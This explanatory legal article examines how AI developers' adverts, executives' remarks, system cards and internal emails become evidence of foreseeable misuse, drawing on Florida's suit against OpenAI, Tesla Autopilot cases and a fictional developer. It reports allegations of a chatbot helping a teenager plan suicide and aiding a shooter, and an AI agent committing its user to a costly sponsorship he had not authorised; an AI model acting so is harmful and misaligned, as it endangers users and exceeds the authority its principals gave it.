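# Developers' own marketing and public statements as evidence of foreseeable AI misuse

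## What developers say, and how their words reach a court

AI developers advertise their products, warn legislators and investors about them, argue over them by email, and publish test results. When a user does harm with a product or is harmed by it, lawyers for the injured and for the state offer these statements as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company in the developer's position would have expected that general kind of harm.

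Florida's suit against OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental-controls page and its line "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reported. The first numbered paragraph reads "Not so." In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, plan his suicide. It also alleges that the chatbot explained to a Florida State University student how to operate a pistol, minutes before he killed two people and injured six in April 2025. According to Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, OpenAI told Reuters after the shooting that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime" and that it had only given factual answers available from public sources.

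Much of the difficulty in these cases is matching a statement to a claim it can support. For example, a slogan about safety is poor evidence that OpenAI foresaw a shooting, but much better evidence that it made a promise to parents, which is a separate legal matter.

### Statements and their audiences

Developers say the most to customers, through adverts and demonstrations that show what a product is for and what to expect of it. Florida cites an OpenAI campaign about a family that uses ChatGPT to help run a 2,000-acre farm, another about a tamale business, and a post with the message that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". It complains that adverts including the farm and tamale ones don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Parents also see an app's age rating in an app store. The store bases this largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, so a low rating is close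 to the developer's own claim about who can safely use the app.

Terms of use address the same customers, but as parties to a contract. They set out who may use the product and for what purposes, and developers rely on them to argue that a harmful use broke the rules. Few people read them. Florida argues that OpenAI's terms are a take-it-or-leave-it text that gives consumers no reasonable chance to understand how the product works.

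Executives speak loosely to the public in interviews, on stage and on social media. Florida has sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. Its lawyers quote his 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" to show that he knew of danger. They also quote him promoting GPT-5 in 2025 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket, to show that OpenAI oversold the product.

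Researchers and regulators are the main readers of system cards, in which developers report a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards. They also read safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. These documents are meant to be candid, which makes them attractive to anyone suing the developer. OpenAI admitted in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model, given unsafe input, may produce content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes the sentence and concludes that OpenAI has known of the problem for years.

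Developers give investors yet another account. A company that offers shares to the public must publish a prospectus, including "risk factors" that describe what could go wrong. Investors who lose money may sue if the prospectus left out a serious risk, so the company's lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

Finally, developers make statements inside the company, in emails, chat messages and memos. These are often the most revealing because nobody wrote them for publication, and outsiders see them only by accident or when someone is forced to disclose them. Some come out through the press. Florida took one email from a *New Yorker* article. In it, Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, told the board that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". Others come out through another party's lawsuit. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,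 had to read from a personal diary to the jury in Elon Musk's case against the company. Florida quoted the diary in its own complaint on 1 June.

### Four bodies of law

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused an injury as a result. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company wanted the injury or even thought of it. The usual phrase is that the company "knew or should have known" of the risk, and for ordinary negligence either actual knowledge (what it knew) or constructive knowledge (what it should have known) is enough. Florida also pleads gross negligence, a more serious claim that depends on conscious disregard for other people's safety, so evidence of what people inside the company were thinking matters much more.

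Under strict product liability, a maker answers for a defective product that injures someone, however careful it was. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and missing or ineffective warnings. A design defect is a flaw in the product's concept that a safer reasonable design would have avoided. Under the test that Florida pleads, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The maker's advertising matters under this test because it shapes what consumers expect, while the maker's state of mind hardly matters.

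Knowledge also matters in a failure-to-warn claim, since a maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. That knowledge must concern the danger at issue in the claim. As the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Seeborg pointed out in April 2026 that what a defendant knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others. A developer's published tests on suicide may therefore do little to help a murder victim's family prove its claim.

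All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI denies. Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company made this argument in asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product.

Consumer protection law covers what a company tells its customers, and a state can enforce it without proving that anyone suffered a physical injury. A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Florida's statute does not require that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company's state of mind affects the penalty. Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and "wilful" includes cases in which the company should have known its conduct was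 deceptive. Fraudulent misrepresentation, which Florida pleads separately, is harder to prove because it traditionally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The misleading words may also come from the product itself. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after state investigators found several characters that presented themselves as psychiatric experts.

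Platform law can end a case before any of these questions comes up. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protection depends on who created the content. What the company knew is generally irrelevant, so an email showing that managers were aware of a harmful post does not by itself remove the immunity. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a service that hosts users' content can lose its protection once it has actual knowledge that the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. A chatbot composes its own answers, and Brown notes that whether Section 230 covers them is still an open question.

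### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of what happened and why the defendant should be held responsible, but doesn't prove it. Florida's lawyers say they make their allegations about the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge, and all others only "upon information and belief". This partly explains why complaints against AI developers contain so many adverts and interviews, since the plaintiff may have little else it can check for itself when it files.

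Some early rulings concern only where and how a case will proceed, not whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. A federal judge returned the Florida suit to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). In February 2026, a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), mostly lists the suits that belong together, including the Raine family's.

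The first substantive ruling usually comes on a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, a Character.AI user. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI was built on a language model whose flaws internal Google reports had revealed. Conway wrote that such allegations, "if true", could support an inference that Google actually knew of the defect. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed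 terms, so no court decided what Google knew.

A case that survives moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The plaintiff can demand internal messages at this stage. The rules of evidence determine whether a jury may then see a given statement, and they make it fairly easy for an opponent to introduce a company's own words. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A refusal means only that there is enough evidence for a jury to consider. Musk's claims reached this point in January 2026, when a federal judge rejected OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests to end them and sent the case to a jury, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

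A plaintiff can ask for a temporary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant while the case continues, as Florida did on 28 September 2026. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Its lawyers argue that the defendants have publicly endorsed restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." To grant such an order, a judge usually has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, but that finding can be overturned at trial.

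A trial is where a judge or jury weighs the evidence from both sides and decides what happened. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media, after lawyers presented the case as one about product design. Such a verdict binds only the parties, and another jury may decide differently. Only an appeal court can set a rule that other courts must follow, and that can take years. Most suits against AI developers have not got that far, so the record on most questions consists of allegations, early rulings and settlements.

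### Alder and its six statements

Real complaints mix dozens of statements with disputed facts, which makes it hard to see what any one statement contributes. A fictional developer is easier to work with. Alder sells an assistant that chats with its users and makes images for them, and over the past two years the company and its staff have made these statements:

- (a) An Alder advert promises that the assistant "never says no".
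- (b) The chief executive remarks in an interview that teenagers use it as a therapist.
- (c) Alder reports in its system card that the assistant fails 2% of self-harm tests, or one in fifty.
- (d) Alder's terms of use forbid children under 13 to use the assistant, and forbid everyone to use it for medical purposes.
- (e) In the prospectus for its share sale, Alder warns investors that people could misuse its technology to make weapons.
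- (f) An employee, in an internal email, asks to delay the launch.

Each has a rough counterpart in the real disputes. For instance, Florida alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation from months to one week so that it could launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

Some of Alder's statements are hard to reconcile. The terms allow a 15-year-old to use the assistant but forbid medical use, and the chief executive has said in public that teenagers turn to it for therapy, which is arguably medical use. Anyone suing Alder could quote the first five statements when they file, but they would need discovery to get the email unless somebody leaked it first.

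## Statements as admissible evidence

After a plaintiff obtains Alder's internal email, a judge must still decide whether the jury may see it. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. State courts, where Florida's case and the twelve grouped California suits are now pending, apply their own rules, which mostly resemble the federal ones but differ on a few points that matter here.

### Why a company's own words come in

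Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts normally exclude it because the jury can't watch the speaker and the other side can't cross-examine them. If a neighbour tells a reporter that Alder's assistant urged a boy to hurt himself, the plaintiff can't use the newspaper article to prove that the assistant did.

Rule 801(d)(2) excludes an opposing party's own statements from this definition. A plaintiff may use against Alder any statement that Alder made, adopted or authorised. The same goes for a statement that an Alder employee or agent made about a matter within the scope of their job while they held that job. The drafting committee's notes, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), explain this as a product of the adversary system, in which a company has little ground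 to complain that it could not cross-examine itself. The committee therefore required no guarantee that the statement is trustworthy. The speaker needs no first-hand knowledge and may be giving only an opinion. The statement also need not be a confession, so both an advert promoting a product's safety and a memo raising concerns about it can qualify.

The federal rule deliberately changed how courts treat employees' statements. Under the older test, courts asked whether making the statement was part of the employee's job, and the answer was usually no, because few companies hire people to make damaging statements. Under the federal rule, it is enough that the statement is about something within the employee's job. The committee contrasts this with California's rule, which covers statements that the company authorised someone to make for it. A junior engineer's worried email may therefore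 be harder to use in a California state court than in a federal court.

### Truth and notice

Suppose an Alder tester writes in March that the assistant gives dosage advice to people who say they want to die. A plaintiff can offer the message to prove that the assistant did this, which helps to show a defect. The plaintiff can also offer it to prove notice, meaning that someone had warned Alder of the danger by March. Notice helps to show that a death in June was foreseeable. The message can serve this second purpose even if the tester exaggerated, because it still gave Alder a reason to investigate.

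The hearsay rule covers only statements that a party offers for their truth, a limit that matters most for statements by outsiders. A plaintiff may therefore use an angry customer's letter or a journalist's question to show what Alder had heard, provided that Alder received it. The committee's notes cite a dispute in which General Motors relied on customers' letters of complaint to explain why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters could explain the decision whether or not the complaints were fair. A plaintiff who uses a letter this way still needs other evidence that the product was defective.

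### Relevance, prejudice and limiting instructions

A statement must also be relevant, meaning that it must make some fact that matters in the case more or less probable. The bar is low, but whether a statement meets it depends on the claim. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Before the 2025 trial, Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to exclude its promotional videos and the public remarks of its chief executive, Elon Musk. She refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*. She reasoned that the videos and remarks helped to show what an ordinary consumer would expect of the car, and that it made no difference whether the driver had seen the videos. Tesla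 could still object at trial to remarks that were clearly about future or fully self-driving cars.

According to Tesla's (2025) motion for a new trial, the judge ruled at the close of evidence that the same remarks were inadmissible as support for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The driver had never heard the remarks, so they had not caused the crash.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. Bloom's order calls exclusion an "extraordinary remedy" that judges should use sparingly. A company can't keep a statement out merely because it is damaging. The objection is strongest against statements that would inflame jurors but prove little.

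When evidence is admissible for one purpose only, Rule 105 requires the judge, on request, to tell the jury so. Jurors in *Benavides* heard about earlier Autopilot crashes, but were instructed to treat them only as evidence that Tesla knew of the crashes, not that a defect had caused them. Tesla later complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had still urged punitive damages because it had ignored a string of similar accidents. A judge can easily give a limiting instruction, but a defendant cannot check whether the jurors followed it.

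### Fixes after the harm

Under Rule 407, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, if a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, a plaintiff may not use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. Bloom allowed evidence of Tesla's December 2023 recall to show feasibility because Tesla had called its technology state of the art. She noted, however, that the question was largely moot, since Tesla did not deny that it could have made that update.

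A blog post that reports both a problem and its fix is a harder case. Two weeks after a user's suicide, for example, Alder might publish this: "We have found that our safeguards weaken in long conversations. From today the assistant will offer a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide." The helpline is a later measure, so Rule 407 bars the family from using it to prove a defect. But the rule can be read to cover only what a company does about a problem, not its report of what was wrong. On that reading, the finding about long conversations is admissible as Alder's own statement, and the judge can redact the rest.

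Alder's best reply is that the finding is itself a warning to users. *Alone and Out of Excuses*, Stephenson's law review article on the rule, lists post-accident warnings first among the protected measures. Alder could add that a user who knew about the weakness might have stopped relying on the assistant. This argument is respectable if the post tells users what to do, but rather weak if it only explains what went wrong.

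Timing may matter more than either argument. Rule 407 covers only measures that follow the injury in the lawsuit. If another user dies a month after the post, that user's family can quote the whole post, including the part about the helpline, and use it to show that Alder had notice. When a product has millions of users, posts will often fall between one injury and the next. The post is weaker evidence of notice for the family of the user who died first, because it shows what Alder knew when it published, not what it knew before the death, unless it mentions when Alder found out.

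### Whose words count

A chief executive's podcast remarks about the company's products are easy to admit against the company, because the executive is authorized to speak for it and the products are within the job. The casual setting affects only how seriously the jury takes the remarks. Dates can still cause trouble. Sam Altman made his remark about the end of the world in June 2015, and OpenAI was not founded until December. Under the wording of the federal rule, the remark is admissible against Altman himself, but not against OpenAI as a statement by its employee.

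A plaintiff must also show that a recording is genuine. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California wrongful-death suit over a crash involving Autopilot, the plaintiffs relied on recordings of Musk praising the system's safety. Tesla would not confirm that the recordings were real. According to Gizmodo, it said it did not have to admit the accuracy of "a statement untethered to its source". Its lawyers argued that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes.

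In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument that Musk's public statements might be fakes "deeply troubling" (Michigan Public, 2023). She wrote that it would let famous people "simply say whatever they like in the public domain" and then hide behind the possibility of a fake. Her remedy was to have Musk questioned under oath about which statements were his (Fortune, 2023). A company that makes the same argument therefore risks having its chief executive questioned for hours. Better deepfakes could make such denials more plausible, and in May 2026 the federal committee on evidence rules was still studying the problem.

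Statements that employees make on their own behalf are harder to classify as evidence. On 8 September 2026, three researchers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, posted about human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His personal estimate of the probability was above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, made a similar post and added that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

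Such a disclaimer helps to show that Anthropic did not authorise a post, but a plaintiff can still rely on the employee category, which depends on the subject of the statement and the speaker's job. Hubinger works on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic could answer that it pays him to do research, not to forecast the end of humanity. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument in federal court, but in California the lack of authority could well keep the post out.

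Relevance would be a bigger obstacle. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. His concern was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, emerging from systems that help build their successors. In a suit over a teenager's death, his estimate would prove almost nothing about the chatbot the teenager used and could easily frighten a jury, so Anthropic would have a strong objection under Rule 403. If the judge overruled it, Anthropic could insist under Rule 106 that jurors hear his qualification about current models at the same time. DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* reproduces the amendment that lets a party do this over a hearsay objection. Anthropic might also object on constitutional grounds if the words were part of a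 campaign for legislation.

Jacob Coxon, whose post the other two were answering, had already resigned. He wrote that "many executives and senior researchers" sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. Because he no longer worked for Anthropic, the post is not the company's statement. The executives' remarks to him would probably qualify as Anthropic's, but the plaintiff would need admissible evidence that they made them, and the obvious way to get it is to call Coxon as a witness. If he then contradicted his post, the jury could treat the post as proof and not just as a reason to doubt him. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801 to allow this from 1 December. Previously, the rule allowed it only for earlier statements made under oath.

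A plaintiff could also argue that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, adopted Coxon's claims by beginning his reply with "Jacob is correct here". Anthropic would say that "here" referred only to the sentence about what AI researchers believe. Even if that argument failed, for any harm after 8 September a plaintiff could offer Coxon's post to show that Anthropic had been warned.

The federal rule covers contractors' statements if the contractors are the company's agents, which roughly means that they act on its behalf and under its control. A worker paid by an outside firm to rate Alder's answers may not be an agent. If that worker writes online "I work for Alder", the judge must consider the claim but needs other evidence to accept it. Even if the worker is not an agent, the worker's complaints give Alder notice once they reach it, and Alder adopts them if it prints them approvingly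 in its system card.

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, so it can't be a party to a lawsuit. An AI assistant's words are therefore neither hearsay nor a party's own statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

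This rarely hurts a family that wants to show what a chatbot told their son, because they offer the transcript as evidence of how the product behaved, as they might offer a photograph of a broken brake. It matters if somebody asks the assistant whether Alder knew of a danger and offers the answer as proof. The committee drafted a Rule 707 to make parties show that such output is reliable, but held the draft back for further study in May 2026. Text that the assistant writes and Alder publishes under its own name is Alder's statement, just as it would be if an advertising agency had written it.

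### Alder's interview and email

The chief executive's remark that teenagers use the assistant as a therapist, statement (b), raises no hearsay problem, even in California. The chief executive may have been relying on usage figures or on an anecdote. In a suit over a 15-year-old who came to depend on the assistant, the remark helps to prove that teenagers used it this way and that Alder knew it by the date of the interview. If the harm came earlier, the remark is much weaker evidence of notice, and the plaintiff would want older emails. Rule 403 is unlikely to keep the remark out, since it is mild and bears directly on the dispute. In a suit over instructions for making a weapon, the remark would be irrelevant.

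How the email, statement (f), can be used depends largely on who wrote it and why. "Please delay the launch" is a request and asserts nothing, so the hearsay rule does not apply. "The self-harm tests aren't finished" is an assertion. In federal court it is admissible for its truth if the author's job involved the tests or the launch, but not if the author worked in payroll and was repeating a rumor. This is so even though the email never left the company, because under the committee's notes a company's internal records can be used against it. In California, a tester may lack authority to speak for Alder, in which case the plaintiff might be able to use the email only to show notice. If the author wanted a delay because the billing system kept crashing, the email has no bearing on self-harm. Alder might also resist handing it over if it was part of a legal consultation or a legally protected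 internal safety review.

### Weight

A company may contradict or explain its own statement, and the jury decides what to believe. Rule 801(d)(2) admits guesses, boasts and second-hand reports along with careful findings, so a statement can be admissible and still prove little. The chief executive's remark about therapy does not show that the use was dangerous or that it injured this teenager. Even an email that describes the exact danger does not prove that a delay would have prevented the harm.

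Jurors may be less exacting. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine two trials over AI products in which internal emails and test results outweigh the company's disclaimers, and the plaintiffs' lawyers tell a simple story of a company that put speed before safety. Because lawyers who defend companies invented these cases, they are mainly evidence of what such lawyers fear.

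In *Benavides*, it is unclear whether Musk's remarks influenced the jury, which put 33% of the fault on Tesla and awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued in a motion that the remarks had probably swayed the jury. But the same motion quotes the plaintiffs' main expert, who thought the punitive award was due to the way Tesla had handled data from the crashed car.

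## Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* wanted the jury to hear Musk's remarks partly because the driver had ignored Tesla's instructions. In such cases, the maker's liability depends largely on whether it should have expected the misuse.

A product's intended use is the use its maker offers it for, and courts judge this partly from the maker's advertising and instructions. A foreseeable misuse is one the maker did not intend but should have expected from ordinary human behaviour. Makers generally have to allow for both, but not for conduct so strange or extreme that no reasonable company would plan for it.

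Marketing can change how a court classifies a use. Suppose a camping stove comes in a box marked "outdoor use only". Someone who lights it in a tent on a wet night is misusing it, though any stove maker should expect that. If the maker's own advert shows a couple cooking in their tent, the maker will struggle to call it misuse. An advert can also encourage misuse indirectly, as when a claim that the stove is too safe to burn anyone makes people more likely to leave it with a child.

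### American product liability tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Judges often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

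Under comment m, one of two official comments on misuse, a seller is responsible only for uses it could reasonably be expected to foresee, and need not guard against every conceivable abuse. The comment also distinguishes foreseeing a use from foreseeing a risk. Experts who know how a mechanical product will be used usually know its physical dangers too, but the dangers of a drug or chemical may be unknowable at the time of sale. Chatbots don't fit either description well. A developer can easily foresee that lonely teenagers will confide in its chatbot, but may not know how the chatbot will answer them after three months of conversation.

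Under comment p, a product is not defective if the user's conduct was so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the seller had no duty to guard against it. The Restatement's example is a student who climbs onto the top bar of a chair's back to reach a bookshelf. If the misuse is more ordinary, the product may still be defective, and the misuse is then relevant to whether the defect caused the injury and how to divide responsibility.

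Some states keep the older consumer-expectations test, which Florida pleads against OpenAI. Under Florida law, a plaintiff can use that test, rely on a safer alternative design, or do both, as Judge Bloom explained in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The Florida Supreme Court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, partly because manufacturers help create the expectations that lead people to buy. Advertising plays a smaller role under the alternative-design test, where it mostly helps show which uses the maker should have foreseen.

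A maker may also argue that the misuse was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so extraordinary that the law treats it as the sole cause of the harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable to the maker. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a 2025 California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A developer can still argue that the user's misuse caused the harm.

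### Rules that write marketing into the definition

Under these tests, a jury decides how much an advert matters. In some fields, legislators and regulators have partly settled that question in advance by including marketing in the definition of intended use.

Article 3(12) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials and statements" and in the technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. These definitions matter most for high-risk systems, which the Act treats as especially dangerous to health, safety or basic rights, and whose providers will have to assess the risks of both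 intended use and foreseeable misuse. A marketing claim can therefore add to the uses a provider must assess. Regulators enforce the Act, but a victim who wants compensation needs some other law.

For decades, American drug and device law has treated a company's own statements as evidence of a product's intended use. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rule on devices, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from labels, adverts, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Software that a company intends for treating a disease may be a medical device and need the agency's authorisation, while nearly identical software sold for conversation may not. Since 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for some other purpose has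 not been enough on its own to make that purpose an intended use. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the federal drug and device statute itself, though they sometimes cite violations as evidence of negligence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive compensates victims of defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The factors courts must consider include how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of its intended users. The directive's explanatory recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the behaviour of children as examples. They add that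 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer's terms of use will carry limited weight in European courts.

### From promotion to misuse

Plaintiffs who rely on marketing usually argue that the company promoted a certain use, that people encouraged in that use predictably begin to misuse the product in a certain way, and that the company should therefore have expected the misuse. *Benavides* is a good test of this argument because the court had a full record, including expert evidence on both sides.

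George McGee was driving home at 62 mph on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, with Autopilot engaged and his foot on the accelerator. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet that the two victims were standing beside. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver".

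Proving that Tesla had promoted the system was easy. A Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and two days before the crash, Musk said that Autopilot would have to check for hands on the wheel for "at least six months or something like that". It was harder to prove that Tesla had promoted this use of this car. Tesla said that Musk was talking about future vehicles, and McGee had bought a version without the hardware for later self-driving. There was also no evidence that he had seen the commercial, but Bloom held that this didn't matter to whether the danger was obvious, just as it didn't matter to what consumers expect. But she dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

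Adverts don't show how people behave, so the plaintiffs needed other evidence that promotion leads to misuse. After an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot for inattention, and he often got round them by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that other owners propped an orange or a water bottle in the steering wheel to fool the sensor. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified at trial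 that Tesla had been having problems with drivers who ignored the car's warnings.

Tesla's lawyers identified the weak point in this evidence. Cummings had conceded before trial that no specific study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. Drivers without Autopilot also run that same stop sign. These points weaken the claim that Tesla's marketing or design caused the crash, but they do little to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a habit that drivers have in every car is easy to foresee.

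Florida law does not hold manufacturers liable for every foreseeable accident, so the plaintiffs also had to prove a defect that substantially contributed to the crash. Their experts proposed specific remedies, such as blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads and shutting it off for a week after three forced disengagements. Bloom thought this was enough for the case to go to a jury. She noted McGee's testimony that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, although he accepted that driving safely was his job.

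The marketing also helped the plaintiffs answer a separate defence. A maker need not warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She held that reasonable people could disagree about that because Tesla and Musk had made so many claims about the system's abilities.

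### The Benavides verdict and the appeal

In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that the choice of the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. Tesla's 33% share of the compensatory damages came to about $43 million, and punitive damages brought the total to $243 million. Tesla later complained that the jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, no earlier American verdict had held Tesla liable for a death in a suit centred on Autopilot. Tesla had successfully blamed the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* differed because the victims were bystanders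 who had not misused the system.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supporting it argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected a car to override a driver who was steering and accelerating. They add that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would make cars brake for phantom threats, and that a reasonably safe product does not become defective because the most reckless customers can misuse it. This argument is a serious objection to the braking theory but a weaker one to the proposal to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since the plaintiffs had evidence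 that General Motors already restricted a similar system this way.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, roughly $130 million. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him in the request. Uthmeier's office is also suing OpenAI under the same consumer-expectations test. The positions are compatible, since his main complaint in the Tesla case is that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote him. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). An Eleventh Circuit ruling on Florida's product liability law will not bind the state courts, where the OpenAI suit now is, though they may find it persuasive.

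### How generally to describe a harm

Almost any harm is foreseeable if the plaintiff describes it loosely enough. Tesla observed in its motion that there have been reckless drivers for as long as there have been cars. Anyone could likewise predict that some unhappy people would talk to a chatbot and that some of them would come to harm. If such a general prediction is enough, the foreseeability requirement excludes almost no claims. But if the plaintiff has to show that the developer foresaw the exact conversation, developers will almost never be liable, because a language model generates a new answer each time.

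Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that courts ask whether the class of failure was foreseeable. Particular failures of an AI system to behave as its developer intended may be unpredictable, but it is predictable that there will be some. Yao accepts that this helps to establish that a developer owed some duty of care, but argues that it is not enough for a court to divide fault between the developer and the user. For that, Yao would have courts read the interaction log to find where the interaction departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. It was foreseeable in general terms that an agent might overcommit its user, but only the details show that he had authorised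 the approach to Davos and not the payment.

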